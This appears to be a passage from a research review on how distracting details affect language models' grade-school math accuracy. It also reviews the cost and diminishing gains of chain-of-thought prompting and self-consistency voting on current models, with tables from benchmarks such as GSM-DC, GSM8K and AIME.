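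The published GSM-NoOp examples don't look very ambiguous. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, and the school-supplies question asks what the shopper should pay now. Without the full set, nobody outside Apple can check how many of the other questions are as clear. The distinction matters less to someone who relies on the answer, because a stray detail can still lead to a wrong total, whether the model misread the question or made a fair guess at its meaning.

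### Counting the distractors

The tests so far add one sentence or clause to a human-written problem. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built problems from scratch to control the number of distractors. Their test is called GSM-DC, for Grade School Math with Distracting Context.

Each problem starts as a graph of quantities, with links showing which quantities depend on which. A program finds the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, adds unneeded ones, and turns them all into sentences in mixed order. In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many meat markets there are. The distractors give the number of supermarkets on a third campus and define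 the number of seafood shops as the sum of three other quantities.

The solution is 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 × 4 = 16. To keep the sums easy, GSM-DC uses arithmetic modulo 5, so 16 counts as 1.

Because the program has the correct chain of steps, it can grade solutions in three ways. Path accuracy is the share of solutions that use all the necessary quantities and no others, even if the values are wrong. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be correct. The third score counts correct final answers.

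Yang and colleagues tested six models with five exemplars and between 1 and 15 distractors. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43 percent with one distractor to 19 percent with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 percent. Adding distractors did more harm on longer problems. Final-answer accuracy fell much less, because a solution that works out an unnecessary quantity and then gives the right number counts as a failure on steps but not on the answer. Step accuracy is a good measure of distraction, but a user would get wrong results less often than it suggests.

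Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as growing with a power of the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta on five-step problems, they give an exponent of 0.49, which would make errors 3.8 times as common with fifteen distractors as with one. The step error rate they report rose only from 57 to 81 percent, so the formula is a rough description at best.

To see how the harm arises, they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 30,000 of these problems with up to 15 steps, with or without distractors. They tested it on problems with distractors. The table gives the results in percent for problem lengths that the model had seen in training.

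| Training problems | Right steps chosen | Right steps and right arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Without distractors | 41.3 | 35.9 |
| With distractors | 74.7 | 73.2 |

The model trained without distractors chose the wrong steps in 59 percent of its solutions, and chose the right steps but miscalculated in another 5 percent. Training with distractors cut these shares to about 25 and 2 percent. Yang and colleagues conclude that distractors disturb both the choice of steps and the arithmetic, but wrong steps account for most of the failures.

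A model trained on problems with many distractors reached 78.0 percent step accuracy on problems with distractors and 82.3 percent on clean ones, compared with 82.0 percent on clean problems for a model trained without distractors. A model trained with only a few distractors did worse on both kinds of problem, scoring 67.3 percent on clean ones.

Few of these gains carried over to longer problems. On distracted problems with 16 to 22 steps, the best training brought step accuracy to 18.6 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for training on clean problems. Adding a verifier that scored partial solutions and guided the search raised the 18.6 percent to 24.2 percent. The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so the gains may not apply to a distractor like the small kiwis.

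### Irrelevant steps in the exemplars

Distractors can also appear in the worked examples. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) added steps to the chains of thought of otherwise correct exemplars, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged. Two of their tasks are addition in base 9 and base 11, where a digit carries over at 9 or 11 instead of 10. In base 9, for example, 86 + 57 = 154.

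Some of the inserted steps were true but irrelevant, such as that the Earth has five oceans. Others were false in base 9, such as 5 + 9 = 14. The table shows GPT-3.5's percentage accuracy with three exemplars, averaged over three amounts of inserted material.

| Task | Method | Clean exemplars | Irrelevant steps | False steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9 | One sampled solution | 46.4 | 32.1 | 13.1 |
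| Base 9 | Self-consistency | 61.5 | 42.1 | 18.5 |
| Base 11 | One sampled solution | 23.9 | 14.5 | 8.1 |
| Base 11 | Self-consistency | 33.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 |

Self-consistency improved every score in the table but did not protect the model from the bad exemplars. In base 9, irrelevant steps reduced its accuracy by a relative 31 percent without voting and 32 percent with it. On GSM-IC, by contrast, voting cut the relative loss from 24 to 8 percent for the same kind of prompt. All the sampled solutions in Zhou's test follow the same flawed exemplars, so voting cannot remove the flaw.

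Even the general improvement from voting is smaller than it appears. Zhou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which is high for arithmetic. In base 9 with clean exemplars, a single solution at a temperature of 0 scored 61.0 percent, almost the same as the 61.5 percent from voting. Much of the gain from voting here came from undoing errors that the high temperature had caused.

These losses are much larger than the one Wang and colleagues measured in 2022, when they replaced the numbers in LaMDA's exemplars with random ones. LaMDA lost 13 percent of its accuracy on GSM8K, while GPT-3.5 lost 72 percent in base 9 with false steps. The most likely reason is that LaMDA had already learned ordinary addition, so its exemplars mainly showed it how to lay out an answer, while GPT-3.5 had to learn the base-9 procedure from its exemplars. GPT-3.5 solved only 7.2 percent of the base-9 problems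 without exemplars, and 6.0 percent with six false steps in each exemplar.

Zhou and colleagues needed only one clean exemplar to repair flawed ones. They showed the model the clean exemplar next to each flawed one, asked it to rewrite the flawed reasoning, and kept only the rewrites that still led to the known answer. They then sampled solutions with the repaired exemplars and took a vote. Accuracy in base 9 rose to 59.2 percent when the original exemplars contained irrelevant steps and to 53.7 percent when they contained false ones. A single clean exemplar alone, without a vote, gave 24.8 percent.

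### Reasoning models

Reasoning models withstand distractors better than ordinary models, though not by as much as their scores on clean problems might suggest. *DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) added distractors to two sets of school problems in Bangla. The distractors gave another person's quantity of the same object, gave a different property of an object in the story, or described events that never took place or were reversed. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker with mathematical training checked that the answers had not changed, so the objection to GSM-NoOp applies less to this test.

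The reasoning model Qwen 3 8B fell from 88.0 to 70.5 percent on the first set and from 81.1 to 66.9 on the second. Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model with a chain-of-thought prompt, fell from 76.8 to 54.3 and from 72.3 to 48.7. The weakest model in the study, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell from 53.7 to 13.0 percent on the second set. All of these models are small, and they may be more vulnerable in a language with less training data. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one irrelevant number to Bangla problems and concluded that two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, were not robust either, though it illustrates this with individual examples.

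Distractors also made the chains of thought longer. Qwen 3 8B wrote about 2,070 tokens per problem on the first set without distractors and 3,660 with them, and its output nearly doubled on the second set. Some of the extra text may have gone into working out which numbers were relevant. Al Nazi and colleagues trained a Gemma 3 12B model to write a graph of the problem and mark each quantity as relevant or not. It averaged 69.4 percent accuracy over all the problems, compared with 71.4 for Qwen 3 8B, and wrote about a ninth as many tokens. Distractors still lowered its accuracy by 12 to 14 points.

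Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave reasoning models questions from eleven datasets, either alone or with a random document, someone else's chat history, or a generated passage that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 2025 AIME competition problems.

| Model | Question alone | Random document | Random chat | Similar but useless passage |
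|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |

The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so a loss of 6 percentage points is about two questions. The two strongest models' losses are therefore small, but almost every entry shows a loss. DeepSeek-R1's drop with the similar passage and the small Qwen model's drops are too large to dismiss.

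Lee and colleagues also report that, when distracting text was present, accuracy declined as models wrote longer chains of thought. They interpret this as models getting more caught up in the distracting text as they reason. Question difficulty could explain part of the pattern, since models tend to write more on problems they find hard and to get those problems wrong more often.

None of these studies of reasoning models measured how majority voting affects the losses, and no published study seems to have tested voting with current models on problems that contain distractors. The evidence that voting helps still comes mainly from tests of OpenAI's 2022 models on GSM-IC.

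The GSM-NoOp failures give some reason to expect less from self-consistency. In the kiwi problem, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B made the same subtraction and got the same wrong answer. On a question about the cost of bread and muffins, o1-preview and o1-mini both subtracted the items that the buyer planned to give away and answered $39 instead of $60. If different models give the same wrong answer, many samples from one model probably do too.

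A vote would help only on questions where the model's most common answer is still the right one. An average such as o1-preview's 77.4 percent doesn't show how many questions are like that. Measuring how many of its errors a vote could remove would require sampling its answer to each question repeatedly.

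## How much do the two methods add to current models, and at what cost?

Written steps still matter a lot for school arithmetic, but current models usually write them unprompted, so telling a strong model to think step by step adds little to its score on GSM8K. Voting also has few errors left to correct on that benchmark, because many models now solve 96 or 97 percent of the questions in a single attempt, and some of the remaining questions are faulty.

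### Two kinds of direct answer

The gain from a chain of thought is a model's accuracy with it minus its accuracy when asked for a direct answer. If the model works through the problem even when the prompt asks for only the answer, the direct score already includes part of the benefit, so the measured gain is smaller.

Ariel and colleagues compared two kinds of answer from each model. For the requested answer, the prompt asked for the answer alone. For the forced answer, the team wrote the beginning and let the model add at most 16 tokens. Each model also answered with "Let's think step by step", and the team averaged every score over 24 versions of the prompt.

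On GSM8K, an average of 43 percent of requested answers ran past 16 tokens, though the share ranged from none to all depending on the model. A language model judged a sample of the answers and found a reasoning step in 63 percent of the long ones and at most 1 percent of the short ones. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points. Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship model, ran with its reasoning mode switched off and answered only 100 of the questions. Each figure in the first row is a separate median, so the gains there are not exact differences between the accuracies.

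| Model | Requested answers over 16 tokens | Requested | Forced | Chain of thought | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 29 open models | 31 | 27.9 | 25.9 | 91.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 54.1 | 33.8 | 94.9 | 40.8 | 61.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 96.4 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 | 70.7 | 68.7 | 96.8 | 26.1 | 28.1 |
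| Qwen4-Max | 76 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 1.4 | 6.1 |

The gain over forced answers roughly measures how much the written steps help, and the gain over requested answers measures how much asking for them helps. Mistral Large 3 gains about 41 points on both measures because it gives a bare answer when asked for one. Qwen4-Max gains 6.1 points from written steps but only 1.4 from the instruction, because it wrote long answers to 76 percent of the questions even when asked for a bare one.

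If long requested answers are as accurate as chains of thought and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, the instruction can only help on the short ones. Short answers make up 24 percent of Qwen4-Max's answers, so the instruction should add about 1.5 points (0.24 × 6.1), which is close to the measured 1.4.

On 100 questions, a gain of 1.4 points is only one or two questions. A larger test of the same model, on 398 competition mathematics questions, found gains of 2.7 points over requested answers (uncertainty range 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 points over forced ones (12.5 to 19.5). The ranges don't overlap, so the gap between the two measures is not due to chance.

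The forced score of 90.2 percent is far above the 15.6 percent that GPT-3 scored on GSM8K with standard prompting in 2022. Qwen4-Max evidently solves most school problems within a few tokens, although memorised answers could account for some of the score, since a model needs no steps to repeat an answer it has already seen.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When the prompt didn't say whether to show working, every GSM8K answer in the 29-model panel was longer than 16 tokens. Requested accuracy was higher when a larger share of answers were long, while forced accuracy stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 percent.

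Exemplars with bare answers reduced the share of long answers more than any instruction did, from 43.7 to 4.0 percent. Standard prompting in 2022 used such exemplars, so its scores probably resemble those for forced answers more than those for requested ones. Gains over forced answers are therefore the fairer comparison with the 2022 gains.

The ranking of models by gain also depends on the measure. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the order of about one in five pairs of models. Published claims that stronger models gain either more or less from a chain of thought may partly reflect how often those models reasoned in their direct answers.

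### The instruction on science questions

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School also found modest gains, but on science questions. For *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, they asked eight models each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. The direct instruction gives a requested answer, so it may hide some reasoning.

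The five models without reasoning training gained between 4.4 and 13.5 points on average, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. The chain-of-thought instruction made reasoning models take 20 to 80 percent longer, an extra 10 to 20 seconds per question.

These gains can't be used to estimate the gains on arithmetic, where written steps usually help more than on other subjects. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of questions answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 points with the instruction, a drop that a single average hides. Written steps gave the model more ways to go wrong on questions it had been answering reliably, and a vote can remove occasional errors of that kind.

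### Repeated sampling on a model that is nearly always right

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested repeated sampling on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with competition problems from MATH-500. The model solved 98 percent with one chain of thought, 99.2 percent with three samples and 99.6 percent with fifteen. Fifteen samples took about 15 times as many tokens as one.

A second model read the sampled solutions and chose the most consistent answer, instead of a plain majority vote deciding it, so that model's mistakes could also affect the score. The test was also small. Loo used 250 questions for the smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and may have used the same number for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since all three of Pro's scores are whole numbers of questions out of 250. If so, Pro's wrong answers fell from five to one, which is four fifths of its errors but only four questions. The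 first two extra samples corrected three of them, and the next twelve corrected one.

Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about 10 samples and dipped slightly beyond 15. Loo concludes that extra samples add noise when a model already solves most problems. But a dip that small could easily be chance on 250 questions, or the second model may compare 20 solutions less reliably than 10, a problem that a program counting votes doesn't have. In Althoubi's tests, plain voting also added little for reasoning models on MATH-500.

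Voting among several solutions may add very little to the newest models' accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which measures how reliably models repeat right answers, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at two levels of effort. At the low setting, the model wrote about 14 thinking tokens per question and was right 94.9 percent of the time on one try. At least one of four tries was right on 97.9 percent of the questions, so choosing among the four answers could add at most 3 percentage points.

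At the very high setting, the model wrote about 204 thinking tokens. A single try was then right 97.8 percent of the time, and at least one of four tries was right 97.9 percent of the time, so a vote could add at most 0.1 percentage points. A little more thinking in one solution had already given nearly all the improvement that three more tries could. More thinking doesn't always help, though. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 96.9 percent with 787 tokens and 96.8 percent with 9,852. The test is not GSM8K, so these figures illustrate the pattern but don't measure it on school arithmetic.

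### The last few points on GSM8K

*SEAL* (2026) reports GSM8K scores between 96.0 and 97.8 percent for eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 24 of the test's 1,319 questions. The older Sonnet and Opus models of the Claude 3.5/4 generation were already in this range, both scoring 97.0 percent according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). The same paper rates 2.7 percent of the questions, about 36, as very hard for the later Claude 4.5 family.

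Some of the questions that models still miss have no proper answer. In one, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". To find such faults, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 300 GSM8K questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 questions as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. That is 9 percent of the 300, although they give the figure as 5 percent in their introduction.

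*KisMATH* (2025) estimates that about 2 percent of the questions are faulty. It compared the official answers to 1,000 questions with those of OpenAI's o3, and found 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong official answers. The estimates probably differ because a loosely worded question can still have an obvious intended answer, so a strict reader would reject the question and a lenient one would accept it. Both checks also miss any faulty question on which the models agree with the official answer.

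The 24 models that Vendrow and colleagues tested made an average of 10.1 errors on the original questions and 5.2 on the cleaned set, so about half of the apparent errors were caused by faults in the test rather than by the models. No model solved all 274 cleaned questions, and the best, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, each missed one.

In one of the real errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many 6-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students. It correctly computed 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737 but then rounded up to 738, as if there had been a remainder. It made this mistake 20 percent of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. A majority vote would remove nearly all of these errors if every such problem had the same 20 percent chance of error, but none if the model always rounds up on the same fifth of the problems.

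Unlike label errors, which lower scores, leakage raises them. Leakage means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) set out to measure its effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model, and kept the resulting set, GSM1k, private.

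A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K shows leakage only if GSM1k is no harder. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then had 14 people solve problems from both sets. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 percent lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models with a larger drop also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K questions, as expected if they had partly memorised it. But even in these models, leakage did not account for most of their ability. Phi-2 lost 6 percent and still solved more than half of the new problems.

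An easier check is to change the numbers in existing questions. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a gap in logical errors of 6 percent for Gemma 2 2B and about 1 percent for GPT-4o. Phi-3 Mini had a gap of 2 percent in the opposite direction, although its family was among the clearest cases on GSM1k. This check may be too weak for a model that has learned a question's solution along with its text.

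For the strongest models, faulty questions probably distort the last few points of a GSM8K score more than leakage does. A model that scores 97 percent misses about 40 questions. If 2 percent of the test is faulty, that is about 26 questions, while a one-point gain from voting is about 13. A gain that small can't show whether voting corrected real errors or matched a few more doubtful reference answers.

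### A cost example in tokens

Ariel and colleagues report the lengths of one Qwen3 model's replies to a problem about dividing 10 by two thirds. The forced answer took 12 tokens, the requested answer 84 and the chain of thought 218. The table uses the 12-token and 218-token lengths for 1,000 questions, and its first two rows use Qwen4-Max's GSM8K scores. The one-point gain from a 40-sample vote is an assumption, and probably generous for a model that already scores 96 percent. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

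| Method | Tokens written per question | Right answers per 1,000 | Extra tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 12 | 902 | |
| One chain of thought | 218 | 963 | about 3,400 |
| Vote over 40 | 8,720 | 973 | about 850,000 |

The chain of thought uses 206 more tokens per question, or 206,000 for the thousand questions, and corrects 61 answers. The self-consistency vote uses 39 further solutions per question, about 8.5 million tokens in all, and corrects 10. If the vote had raised accuracy by 17.9 points, as it did for PaLM in 2022, the same tokens would have produced 179 more right answers, at about 47,500 tokens each. It now corrects fewer answers for the same number of tokens because there are far fewer errors left to correct.

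Self-consistency uses more tokens with reasoning models, because each solution is longer. The Qwen 3 8B model in the Bangla tests wrote about 2,070 tokens per problem, so 40 samples would take about 83,000. Long solutions can also exceed token limits. When Ariel and colleagues tested eight open models with the reasoning mode on, a cap of 30,720 tokens cut off 11.4 percent of the GSM8K solutions. The models averaged 84.6 percent accuracy in this mode and 95.5 percent with it off and an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Most of the difference came from the models whose solutions were cut off most often.

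### Stopping when the samples agree

Drawing all 40 samples is wasteful when the first few agree. In 2023 Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues proposed Adaptive-Consistency, which draws samples one at a time and stops once the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. According to Loo, it reduced the number of samples by up to 7.9 times and accuracy by less than 0.1 percent.

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) sets out the stopping rule. Let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer, v₂ the number for the runner-up, and θ the leader's long-run share of the votes for these two answers. The rule starts with every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, so after the votes θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops when the probability that θ is above one half exceeds a threshold.

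If all the answers match, the probability that θ is above one half is 1 − (1/2)^(v₁+1). This is 93.75 percent after three answers and 96.9 percent after four, so with a 95 percent threshold the rule stops after four. If a rival answer has one vote, the rule stops at 6 to 1, and if the rival has two votes, it stops at 8 to 2.

If nine questions in ten stop after the first four answers agree and the tenth uses all 40 samples, the average is 7.6 solutions per question, or about 1,660 tokens in the example above instead of 8,720. The rule only predicts whether the leading answer will stay ahead, so an error that produces four identical wrong answers ends the sampling just as quickly.

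*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes several later stopping rules that use other evidence. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, from 2024, stops when all the answers in a recent window agree, regardless of earlier answers. Others add the model's own token probabilities, or a trained network that rates the reasoning in each solution. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) covers methods with statistical guarantees that the leading answer so far is the model's most common answer, or that it has more than half of the probability.

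The same paper cites theoretical work showing that, when the top two answers are close, the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between them for self-consistency, but only with the inverse of the gap when a verifier picks the best sample. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the samples needed for a vote and doubles those needed for a verifier. Stopping rules save least on these close questions, since no early lead appears.

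Two matching solutions of different kinds can be better evidence for an answer than several of the same kind. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* alternates between chains of thought in words and programs that a computer runs, and treats agreement between the two as a very strong signal that the answer is correct, so two samples can be enough. The Beta rule runs alongside and can still end the sampling if the two kinds never agree.

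A drawback of stopping rules is that the total number of samples isn't known in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) fixes the total first. Its method draws a few samples for every question, then gives the rest of the budget to the questions whose first answers disagree, for example by dividing 16 samples unevenly among four questions.

These rules reduce the number of solutions but do not shorten any of them. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) points out that each solution, once started, runs to its end, including a late stretch that uses most of a reasoning model's computation and achieves little. Its method votes early and drops some solutions before they finish, and can be combined with a stopping rule.

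### Voting only on hard questions

A system can also decide whether to vote. Yang and colleagues found that voting sometimes made their small models less accurate. They had each model write one greedy solution first, and a small program called a gate used signals from that solution to decide whether to accept it or hold a vote. One signal was the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the steps, which tends to be small when the model is unsure.

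If the gate calls a vote of N samples on a share p of the questions, and the greedy solution counts as one of the votes, the average cost in solutions per question is

C = 1 + (N − 1)p.

With N = 5, a gate that skips the vote on 45 percent of questions generates an average of 1 + 4 × 0.55 = 3.2 solutions per question instead of 5, or 36 percent fewer. Skipping the vote on 99 percent of questions reduces the number by 79 percent. Yang and colleagues found gate settings across this range that kept 98.1 to 98.8 percent of the accuracy of voting on every question. These estimates are rough because the models solved only 15 to 36 percent of the problems with voting, and the lower bounds of the estimates are between 76 and 86 percent.

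A perfect gate, which would vote only on the questions where voting turned a wrong answer into a right one, would have beaten constant voting in all twelve comparisons with 23 to 30 percent of the compute. In 80 to 90 percent of the cases where voting replaced a right greedy answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Keeping the greedy answer unless another answer wins at least three votes would avoid most of these losses but also give up some of the gains.

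On a larger model that already solves 97 percent of GSM8K, a perfect gate could limit a 40-sample vote to the remaining 3 percent, for an average of 1 + 39 × 0.03, or about 2.2 solutions per question. A real gate would have to identify those questions from one solution each, and the wrong solutions may look as confident as the correct ones.
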